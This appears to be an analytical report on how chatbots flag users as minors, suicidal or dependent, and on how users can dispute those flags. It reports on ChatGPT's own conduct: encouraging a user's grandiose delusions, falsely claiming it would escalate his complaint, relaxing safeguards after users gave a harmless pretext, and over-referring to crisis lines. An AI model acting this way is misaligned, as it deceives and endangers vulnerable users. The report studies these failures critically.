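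A 12% miss rate among 100 million young users would mean 12 million minors judged to be adults. Fewer may have got the adult version, because a stated age under 18 can also put an account in the teen version. Misses are also presumably more common among 17-year-olds than among 13-year-olds, whose habits and homework look less like an adult's. If so, the average missed minor is at less risk than the phrase "a child in the adult version" suggests.

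In the newest test, ChatGPT failed to act on clear signs that a user was a minor. Between late August and late September 2026, testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts, during and after school hours, about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and getting lifts from their parents. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. Its replies acknowledged this, and some gave the age correctly, but no account moved to the teen version and nobody had to verify their age.

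This seems at odds with OpenAI's promise, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, to automatically place anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 in the teen version. OpenAI may mean an age stated at sign-up. If so, a child who claims to be an adult on the form and later gives their real age in conversation is still treated as an adult.

The test can't replace the 12% figure. It covered too few accounts to give a rate, the testers were playing parts, and software that relies partly on an account's age and pattern of use may need more than a week to reach a conclusion. OpenAI disputes the institute's findings in general. WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety* reports the company's objection that the testing may have taken place before all the parental controls were active. That could explain some missing alerts to parents, but not the results of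 the age test, because those accounts belonged to supposed adults and had no parental controls. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute, which makes a bias against the company less likely.

There is no published rate for how often adults are wrongly flagged as minors, and OpenAI concedes only that its prediction is "not perfect". The 5% in the worked example could be several times too high or too low, and a different rate could change the choice between remedies. OpenAI could easily provide a better figure, since it knows how many people it has flagged and how many of them later proved they were adults. That count would be a minimum, because it would leave out adults who never tried to prove their age.

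### When the condition is rare

Flags for a suicidal crisis have a very different base rate. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That gives a base rate of 1,500 people per million, which is only rough because it will include some people who are in no danger and miss others who are.

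Suppose that a very good classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Both figures are invented. In a million users it then flags:

- 1,425 of the 1,500 people with the condition
- 9,985 of the 998,500 people without it

Seven in every eight flags are wrong. For even half of them to be right, the classifier would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 700 of the people who are not suicidal. Because it runs every week, about 41% of users who were never suicidal would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year if the errors were random. The errors probably fall repeatedly on the same users, such as novelists and widows, which is worse for them but means that fewer users are wrongly flagged overall.

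Two out of three users given the age flag were minors, but a crisis flag has only a one in eight chance of being right before the user has said anything.

How strongly a denial suggests that a flag is wrong depends on how often people in danger also deny being at risk. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that about 41% of people who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with about 14% of people who did not die by suicide. About 59% of those who died and 86% of those who did not had therefore expressed none. If not expressing suicidal thoughts counts as a denial, a denial multiplies the odds that the flag is wrong by about 1.5 (the likelihood ratio, 86 ÷ 59).

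That is the same ratio as the one assumed for "I'm an adult", so the widow's denial is no stronger as evidence than the subscriber's declaration. A user who makes that declaration is still more likely than not to be a minor, while a widow's denial raises the odds that her flag is wrong from 7:1 to about 10:1. The results differ because her flag was already likely to be wrong before she denied it.

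The ratio is only a rough guide. The studies measured deaths over long periods, whereas a chatbot company wants to know whether someone has a plan this week, and a person with a plan for tonight may be more likely to deny suicidal thoughts than one who will be in danger next year. Not mentioning suicidal thoughts is also different from denying them when asked. Still, the studies support treating a denial as weak evidence of safety and not as evidence of danger.

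If the service dropped every safeguard whenever someone denied being suicidal, it would stop imposing them on about 8,600 of the 9,985 users it had wrongly flagged, but it would also remove them from about 840 of the 1,425 it had correctly flagged. That is a reason to keep showing the widow a helpline number after her denial, but not a reason to alert her sister.

Saying "I'm fine" three times is little more evidence of safety than saying it once, because someone who hides a suicide plan the first time will probably hide it the third time too. New information can be stronger evidence, but only if a person in danger would be less likely to say it. For example, a widow might explain a remark about dinner by saying she still lays two places out of habit, but a suicidal widow could truthfully say the same. Her plan to visit her sister on Sunday is better evidence, though people in danger also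 make plans.

### How often people game the remedies

The best figures concern children who give a false age when they open an account. In *Children's Online User Ages* (2022), the British regulator Ofcom reported that about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had a stated age of 18 or over. Not all of them had set out to pose as adults. A child who claimed to be 13 in order to join at eight would be recorded as 18 by the age of 13.

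The survey therefore shows that false ages are common, but not that a third of flagged minors would lie to remove a flag. The true share could be higher, because a teenager who has just lost features has a stronger motive to lie than a child filling in a form. It could also be lower, because some teenagers wouldn't bother. The 60% in the worked example is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement for a chatbot.

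In ChatGPT's system, self-declaration also matters less when a user disputes a flag than at sign-up. A flagged 16-year-old gains nothing by writing "I'm 19", because OpenAI asks for an identity check. But a 16-year-old who gave a false birth year at sign-up avoids the protections unless the age prediction flags him. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers registered accounts for ages from 13 to 19 and never had to prove any of those ages.

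In *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?*, Roussel (2026) offers the opinion that behavioural prediction needs support from verifiable checks, without giving data on how many minors get past the software. OpenAI has promised to keep improving the protections, "especially to address attempts to bypass our safeguards" (The Independent, *ChatGPT will now predict your age*), but it hasn't said how many such attempts succeed.

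Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. In January 2026 its government announced that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. In a country of some 27 million people, that suggests the platforms could identify many young users once the law required it. But some children had several accounts, and the figure leaves out under-16s who opened new accounts or passed age checks they should have failed.

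In Britain, pornography sites and some other services had to introduce strict age checks by 25 July 2025. Virtual private networks (VPNs) can make a user appear to be in another country, and Proton, which sells them, reported that hourly sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400%. Some of the new customers were surely teenagers, but adults who didn't want to show their passport to a pornography site had the same reason to sign up. The rise is evidence that many people avoided the checks, but it doesn't measure how many of them were the children the checks were meant to protect.

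Users can also get round a safeguard by giving an innocent reason for a dangerous request. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT relaxed its safeguards when he gave a harmless purpose for his questions. OpenAI denies causing his death and says he broke its rules by bypassing its protections and ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which the share of harmful answers to accounts registered to 13-year-olds rose from 41% to 82% after researchers tried to get round the safeguards.

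The novelist writing about a suicidal soldier makes the same kind of claim honestly. He has no document to prove he is writing a book, and he is quite likely to mention it only after a refusal, just as someone making it up would. The rest of the conversation can help tell them apart. Forty pages of manuscript make his claim more likely to be true, but if he said earlier that he wants to hurt himself, the claim is a poor reason to answer a dangerous question. Even a true claim can't justify every answer, because a novelist in despair could use dangerous information as easily as anyone else.

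Withdrawn disclosures are even harder to judge. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers, using an account registered to a 13-year-old, described three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. The tester then said it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it and not tell anyone. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it did recommend talking to an adult. Teenagers do make jokes like this, but one who had told the truth and then got scared would write the same message. The retraction is therefore probably weak evidence either way, and the request for secrecy adds little. ChatGPT could have accepted that the user might be joking and still kept the disclosures, which were its only evidence that the symptoms might be real.

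If ChatGPT's teen version often fails, a minor who gets out of it loses less protection. For the same tests, the institute had psychiatrists pick out 201 prompts that called for a referral to some kind of help. The teen version named a crisis hotline in 23% of its answers to them, compared with 33% for teen accounts before the launch, although the underlying model may also have changed in between. The teen version reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, however. A 16-year-old who talks his way into the adult version might therefore lose real protection from sexual content but much less protection in a crisis.

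### When strict remedies drive people away

Even a remedy that nobody can misuse may fail to keep people safe, because a teenager who can't get out of the teen version of one service can move to another that doesn't have one. Xu and colleagues expect restrictions in general to have this effect, and Swedish gamblers who excluded themselves from gambling in Sweden often continued on foreign sites.

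The clearest measurement comes from research on age checks for pornography sites. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in American states that had passed age-check laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. They chose their methods before looking at the results. After the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied fell by about 51%. Searches for a large rival that didn't comply rose by about 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by about 24%.

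This is good evidence that people switch when they can find a close substitute with one search. It is weaker evidence about teenagers, because search data don't include anyone's age. It may also overstate the effect of age checks, because in many of these states the complying site blocked everyone instead of checking ages. A 48% rise in searches for the rival doesn't mean that half of the complying site's visitors went there.

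Users may be less likely to leave a chatbot than a pornography site. ChatGPT's teen version still helps with homework, and a 15-year-old who leaves it loses his old conversations. But a teenager who wants a romantic companion can use another app for that and keep ChatGPT for algebra. Nobody has measured how many teenagers do this.

The worked example can be used to estimate how many minors would have to leave for other services to change the choice of remedy. The identity check keeps 83,600 flagged minors in the teen version, and self-declaration keeps 35,200. Suppose none of them would leave under self-declaration, and the other services are as harmful as ChatGPT's adult version. Then more than 58% of the minors kept in by the identity check would have to leave before it left minors worse off than self-declaration would. If the other services are twice as harmful, the figure is 29%. Either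 share seems high if the safeguard is a moderate content filter, but 29% wouldn't be surprising if it removed something teenagers badly wanted.

Adults leave too, and their departures count as a harm of the age check rather than as escapes from a protection they needed. A subscriber who cancels because he won't send anyone a selfie loses a service he was entitled to use, although the company's records may make it look as though a suspected minor has left.

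### When strict remedies teach people to hide

People in distress can also keep using a service but disclose less. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, asked 66 psychotherapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalised against their will; shame mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or they had some control over it.

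Everyone in the study had concealed such thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is. But it is a reason to take the fear seriously, because these people hid their thoughts from a professional they had chosen to see for help. Some patients whom Yarborough and colleagues interviewed about suicide-risk software had the same fear of coercion. A chatbot can't send anyone to hospital, but it can trigger a message to a father, and the user may not know what will happen next.

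Concealment weakens the safeguard in two ways. The software misses more people because it has less to detect, and denials lose their value as evidence. If fear of an alert raised the share of people in danger who deny it from 59% to 80%, the likelihood ratio would fall from about 1.5 to less than 1.1. The service would then have good statistical grounds for ignoring all denials, including the widow's, even though she had hidden nothing and the service's own severity had led others to conceal their danger.

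A service shouldn't necessarily drop a safeguard whenever someone objects. In the crisis example, accepting every denial means losing 59% of the people the classifier found. Ignoring denials would be as bad only if it scared the same share of those people into saying nothing. A helpline number is unlikely to do that, because users can easily ignore it. Alerting a relative might be much more likely to silence some users, especially those who have already had police come to their home.

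A milder problem is that people may stop noticing safeguards they see too often. The Youth AI Safety Institute also sent ChatGPT 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that its experts thought needed no crisis resource, and 27 of the answers included one. The institute worries that teenagers who keep getting these referrals may no longer read them by the time they need one. This is plausible but untested. A company could easily test it by checking whether people open the fifth helpline notice as often as the first.

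People seem to fear the consequence more than the difficulty of disputing it. The clients in Blanchard and Farber's study wanted to be able to talk about suicidal thoughts without risking a hospital admission, more than they wanted a better way to contest one. A company that makes its alerts hard to refuse therefore has to take into account the people who will never write the sentence that triggers one. The novelist did write it, knowing that his brother might hear of it. If his brother had been the person he was most afraid of, he might have typed it as the soldier's line and said nothing more.

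## Choosing remedies for a given flag and checking that they work

The late-night subscriber needs somewhere to show his passport. But a passport won't stop helpline numbers appearing under his novel, and the widow has nothing comparable to show. A single appeals form for every flag would fail many of the people who used it, so a designer has to fit the remedies to the flag. Five questions settle most of the choices:

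1. Can the user prove that the flag is wrong? If so, a dispute can end with a document. Otherwise someone has to weigh an explanation.
2. How long does the condition last? A correction can be permanent only if the condition can't come back.
3. Can the company undo the harm if it makes a mistake? If it can't, a trained person should look at the case before the company acts.
4. How much does the safeguard take away? The more it takes, the better the company's evidence should be, and the stronger an adult's claim to refuse.
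5. Does anyone else learn of the flag? If so, the user needs a warning beforehand and a say in who that person is.

| | Account predicted to be under 18 | Message suggesting a suicidal crisis | Months-long pattern suggesting dependence or delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Usually possible with ID | None, though the user can explain | None, and the user may be sincerely mistaken |
| Duration | Ends on a known birthday | Often hours or days, and it can return | Months, with no clear end |
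| Undoing a mistake | Easy for a restricted adult, harder for a child who saw adult material | Impossible after a death or an alert | Partial, since lost friends or money may not come back |
| What the safeguard takes | Some content and features | Little for a phone number, a lot for an alert | Perhaps a relationship the user values |
| Who else learns | The company that checks IDs | A contact, if the service sends an alert | Nobody, unless the company adds an alert |

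The crisis flag gets mixed answers because one remark can lead the system both to show the user a phone number and to message their sister. Choosing remedies for each consequence works better than choosing them for the flag as a whole.

### An account predicted to be under 18

The notice for an age flag should tell users which age category they were put in, what has changed as a result and how to correct the category. OpenAI's email and prompt are a reasonable start. The dispute process needs at least two kinds of check, a person to help users when none of the checks suits them, and a published deadline.

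Letting users repeat the same check is a poor substitute for offering a different one. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, criticised social media platforms for letting under-16s retake an age check until it put them at 16 or over, according to Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*. The regulator also noted that face scans make more errors near the age limit.

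The blog Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors in such tests from deterministic ones. If a face scan wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in ten, at random, she has a 41% chance of getting through in five tries. If the errors are deterministic, the software misjudges the same face in the same way each time, so a 19-year-old it judges to be 16 will fail every retry. A service could allow one retry for a blurred photo and then switch to another method.

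When a user claims to be an adult, the service should open a review and perhaps unlock the mildest features. It can accept "I'm 17" without checking. Anyone content with the teen version should be able to turn age prediction off without providing any proof.

When an adult successfully disputes an age flag, a child who shares the device may lose protection too. Roussel points out that a minor can inherit an "adult" profile from someone else's use of a shared device. Verification could make this worse, because OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once its owner has verified. If a father verified with his passport, his daughter would also be treated as an adult when she used his account on the family tablet. The remedy is to give her a separate profile, since rejecting his proof of age wouldn't make the tablet any safer.

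### A message suggesting a suicidal crisis

A user's objection has to reach the system that made the judgement. If the widow tells Claude that the helpline banner was a mistake, she may be telling the wrong system. Anthropic explains that a separate detection system, not Claude, triggers the banner. Claude can change its tone after her explanation, but unless the designers connect the two, the banner may reappear when she next mentions dinner.

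The novelist would lose a dispute over the banner under his chapter, because Anthropic designed its self-harm classifier to flag fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. He needs an opt-out from the banner instead, with a short delay and an expiry date.

Alerts to a trusted contact need a fuller procedure. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human reviewers only if the user has received the warning about a possible alert. The sample message to the contact leaves out the chat and states that the system may have misinterpreted it. These are good protections, but the page describes no way for the user to send the reviewers an explanation. A text box under the warning would allow this, and it should appear immediately because OpenAI aims to finish reviews in under an hour.

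Critics disagree about how much a user's denial should count. Common Sense Media (2026) praised Claude because it "holds firm even when users push back" after testers signalled a crisis. A chatbot that accepted the widow's explanation might do worse in such a test. But it could meet both concerns by keeping the number on the screen while no longer treating her as suspect. A better test would have some testers play people who are in danger and deny it, and others play people with a harmless explanation.

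Someone who wanted firmer safeguards could also cite the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, best friend and therapist had not known how bad things were. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, in which it played a therapist called Harry.

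A death like hers matters far more than a widow's irritation. That is a good reason to keep checking the messages of people who say they are fine. It is a weaker reason for alerts that nobody can refuse. Someone hiding her despair from her family might also have hidden it from software that could tell them, though nobody can know what she would have done.

Privacy advocates, by contrast, worry about false flags. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, the Future of Privacy Forum says there is little consensus on which signals best predict suicide risk, and asks whether automated systems will flag harmless frustration or hypothetical remarks. This uncertainty matters much more when a flag triggers an alert than when it only shows the user a phone number.

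### A pattern that lasts for months

A man who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening since April can't prove that he isn't dependent on it. The notice should report the pattern without a diagnosis, for example: "You've talked here on 80 of the last 90 evenings, and you've twice mentioned cancelling plans to do so." He can check that against his memory and respond to it. Perhaps his shifts changed, or he was glad of an excuse to avoid the people he had plans with.

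The software would have to allow for such answers. Sharma and colleagues used rating instructions under which an introvert who says he prefers his own company counts as having no vulnerability. If the man explains himself, the service could stop the reminders for a couple of months and resume them only if something changes. It could also ask him what he wants from the chats, and later whether he is getting it. He should be free to refuse both the reminders and the tracking, since a habit like his is rarely an emergency.

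Flags for delusional beliefs are harder to handle, because someone who holds such a belief will sincerely dispute the flag. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words from the episode and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

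Because the tools flag the chatbot's messages, they could be used for a safeguard that makes no judgement about Brooks and so leaves him none to dispute. Software could check the replies and stop the chatbot from confirming such claims. This would address part of the cause, since CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* notes that delusions can happen when chatbots encourage grandiose or paranoid ideas. Brooks could not reasonably demand an opt-out, because a company may refuse to let its product tell users that they are saving the world.

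Once Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, which Adler lists among its false promises. A complaint button should therefore be outside the chat and give users a receipt, so that they don't have to rely on the chatbot's claim that their complaint reached anyone.

A privacy critic would object to monitoring anyone for months. OpenAI already keeps "safety summaries", which it describes as short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, turning off memory doesn't disable safety features that use such context. This may be justified when a life could be at stake, because a dangerous request can look harmless on its own. But people who turn memory off will probably assume that nothing carries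 over, so the service should explain beside the switch that some context still does, and let them see and correct the notes.

### Responding to situations without storing a label

Checking replies instead of classifying people is close to a more general recommendation by Xu and colleagues that services respond to a "vulnerability situation". This combines the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the relationship that is forming and the technical setting, such as a companion that is always available. One example they use to argue against group rules is a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Rules for older, ill and isolated people might all apply, and a system would have to pick the strictest rule or the first one it matched.

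In their scheme, the system looks for cues in the conversation, identifies the situations present and adjusts its reply. It escalates if the danger is severe and immediate, and it revises the assessment as things change. Four rules limit what it may do:

- It infers only what the reply requires. It can avoid endorsing a belief in persecution without deciding whether the user has psychosis.
- It keeps no lasting classification of the user.
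- Users can disagree with an assessment, and their disagreement affects the conversation.
- Intrusive measures need a serious situation, and reversible ones come first.

This would make several remedies unnecessary. The widow wouldn't need a way to clear her record, so she would have to ask for only three of the four goods a remedy might restore: knowledge, belief and authority. She wouldn't need to verify anything or opt out of a stored label, and nobody would have to declare a diagnosis at sign-up to get a careful answer. She would still need notice and a chance to object before an alert was sent. The woman recovering from an eating disorder could still have the service store her request about diets, since a request isn't a classification.

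Xu and colleagues acknowledge that considering situations alone isn't enough to protect minors, so they let age raise the starting level of caution even when nothing a child writes reveals a risk. But the service has to learn the subscriber's age somehow, and any method of estimating it will be wrong for some adults, so subscribers still need a way to dispute the estimate.

Attachment is also hard to handle, because a service can hardly detect it without storing some information between conversations. A compromise might be to keep a dated note of what happened and delete it later, but a note such as "has mentioned no friends since April" will look like a label to anyone who reads it. Xu and colleagues also concede that current systems cannot reliably recognise situations or intervene gently in attachment.

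The study of role-play companions by Deng and colleagues gives another reason to consider who the user is. The vulnerable groups' moods were consistently lower than the healthy group's while they used the companions, and the researchers conclude that developers shouldn't assume all users face the same risk. This is suggestive, but people with high depression scores would probably have had lower moods even without a chatbot.

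Xu and colleagues want systems to take disagreement into account but never to treat agreement as authorisation, because people who are under pressure, or who have gradually handed over their judgement, may agree contentedly. If the man's contentment doesn't show that his evenings are his own choice, it isn't obvious why his objection to a reminder should carry more weight. Perhaps the best reading is that an objection should always change the manner of a response, and should end a safeguard when being wrong would do little harm.

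### What to measure

A company can follow all of this advice and still have remedies that hardly anyone manages to use, so it needs to count what happens after a flag.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged users told | Whether notices go out | Many people may never open the email |
| Shares who start and finish a dispute | Where people give up | Few disputes may mean few errors or a hidden button |
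| Time to decision | Whether corrections come soon enough to matter | An average hides the few who wait for months |
| Outcomes by disability, language and possession of documents | Whom the remedy shuts out | People who never try don't appear in the figures |
| What happens to released users | Whether people who needed protection escaped it | Problems may surface on another service |

Completion rates are most useful when the company can compare them between wrongly and rightly flagged users, because their ratio is the likelihood ratio. Breaking outcomes down by group is awkward, since asking everyone about disability would create another sensitive record. The company could ask volunteers instead, or pay people with different languages, disabilities and documents to go through the process. Outcomes may also depend on location, as Tech Times UK reports that ChatGPT's alerts to parents varied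 across four countries in tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

Outsiders can use test accounts too. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes testers who opened 50 accounts with a stated age of 16, the youngest the law allows. Nine of ten platforms never asked for proof. Fifty accounts are enough to show that platforms often don't check age at sign-up, but too few to estimate how often a check makes mistakes.

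Measuring missed cases requires a separate survey, because they leave no flags to count. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reports on an eSafety study following more than 4,000 children and a parent of each. The share of children with accounts on restricted platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in the three months after Australia's ban began. Just over half of children said an account had stayed active because nobody had asked them to prove their age. The government's count of 4.7 million removed or restricted accounts leaves out accounts that stayed active.

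Released users are the most delicate group to follow. If the company keeps estimating the subscriber's age to check whether it was right to release him, it hasn't really stopped assessing him. It could ask a random sample of released users for permission to check again after a few months.

### Why overturn rates mislead

Suppose a company flags 10,000 people, 500 dispute their flags and 400 win. Neither the 80% of disputes that succeeded nor the 4% of all flags that were overturned shows what share of the flags were wrong.

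If the company decided all 500 disputes correctly, at least 400 of the 10,000 flags were wrong, or 4%. The other 9,500 people didn't dispute their flags, so the total number of wrong flags could be anywhere from 400, if all of theirs were right, to 9,900, or 99%, if all of theirs were wrong. Some may have kept quiet because the flag was right. Others may have missed the notice, lacked ID or not cared about the restriction.

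To narrow the range, the company has to check a random sample of the 9,500 silent users. If it checks 400 and finds that 100 were wrongly flagged, it can estimate that about 2,375 of the 9,500 were. Adding the 400 users who contested their flags and won brings the estimate to about 28% of all flags, give or take about four percentage points.

This works only if the company can find out whether the flag was correct for nearly everyone in the sample. If 240 of the 400 agree to a check and 60 of those were wrongly flagged, the share of the whole sample wrongly flagged could be anywhere from 15% to 55%, depending on how many of the 160 who declined were also wrongly flagged. An age check should therefore be as easy as possible for the people sampled. For crisis flags, clinicians could read the conversations and speak to users who are willing, though some cases would remain a matter of judgement.

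Anthropic's figures for accounts banned for breaking its policies, rather than flagged for vulnerability, show the same problem at full scale. The first three rows come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from those rows.

| | July to December 2024 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
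| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4% | 11% |
| Possible share of wrong bans | 0.1% to 97% | 0.4% to 97% |

The ranges are approximate because some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. The success rate more than doubled, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or received better ones.

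### What companies publish

Anthropic publishes figures on appeals against bans, but not on crisis banners or how many users found one misplaced. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 620 government requests for user data other than content in the first half of 2026, 146 requests for content, and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation. It gives no figures for age flags, disputes or errors. OpenAI states a target of reviewing possible alerts within one hour, without a record of how long reviews take.

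Companies say more about how their models reply. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real conversations, but the test doesn't measure whether a wrongly flagged user could get the flag corrected.
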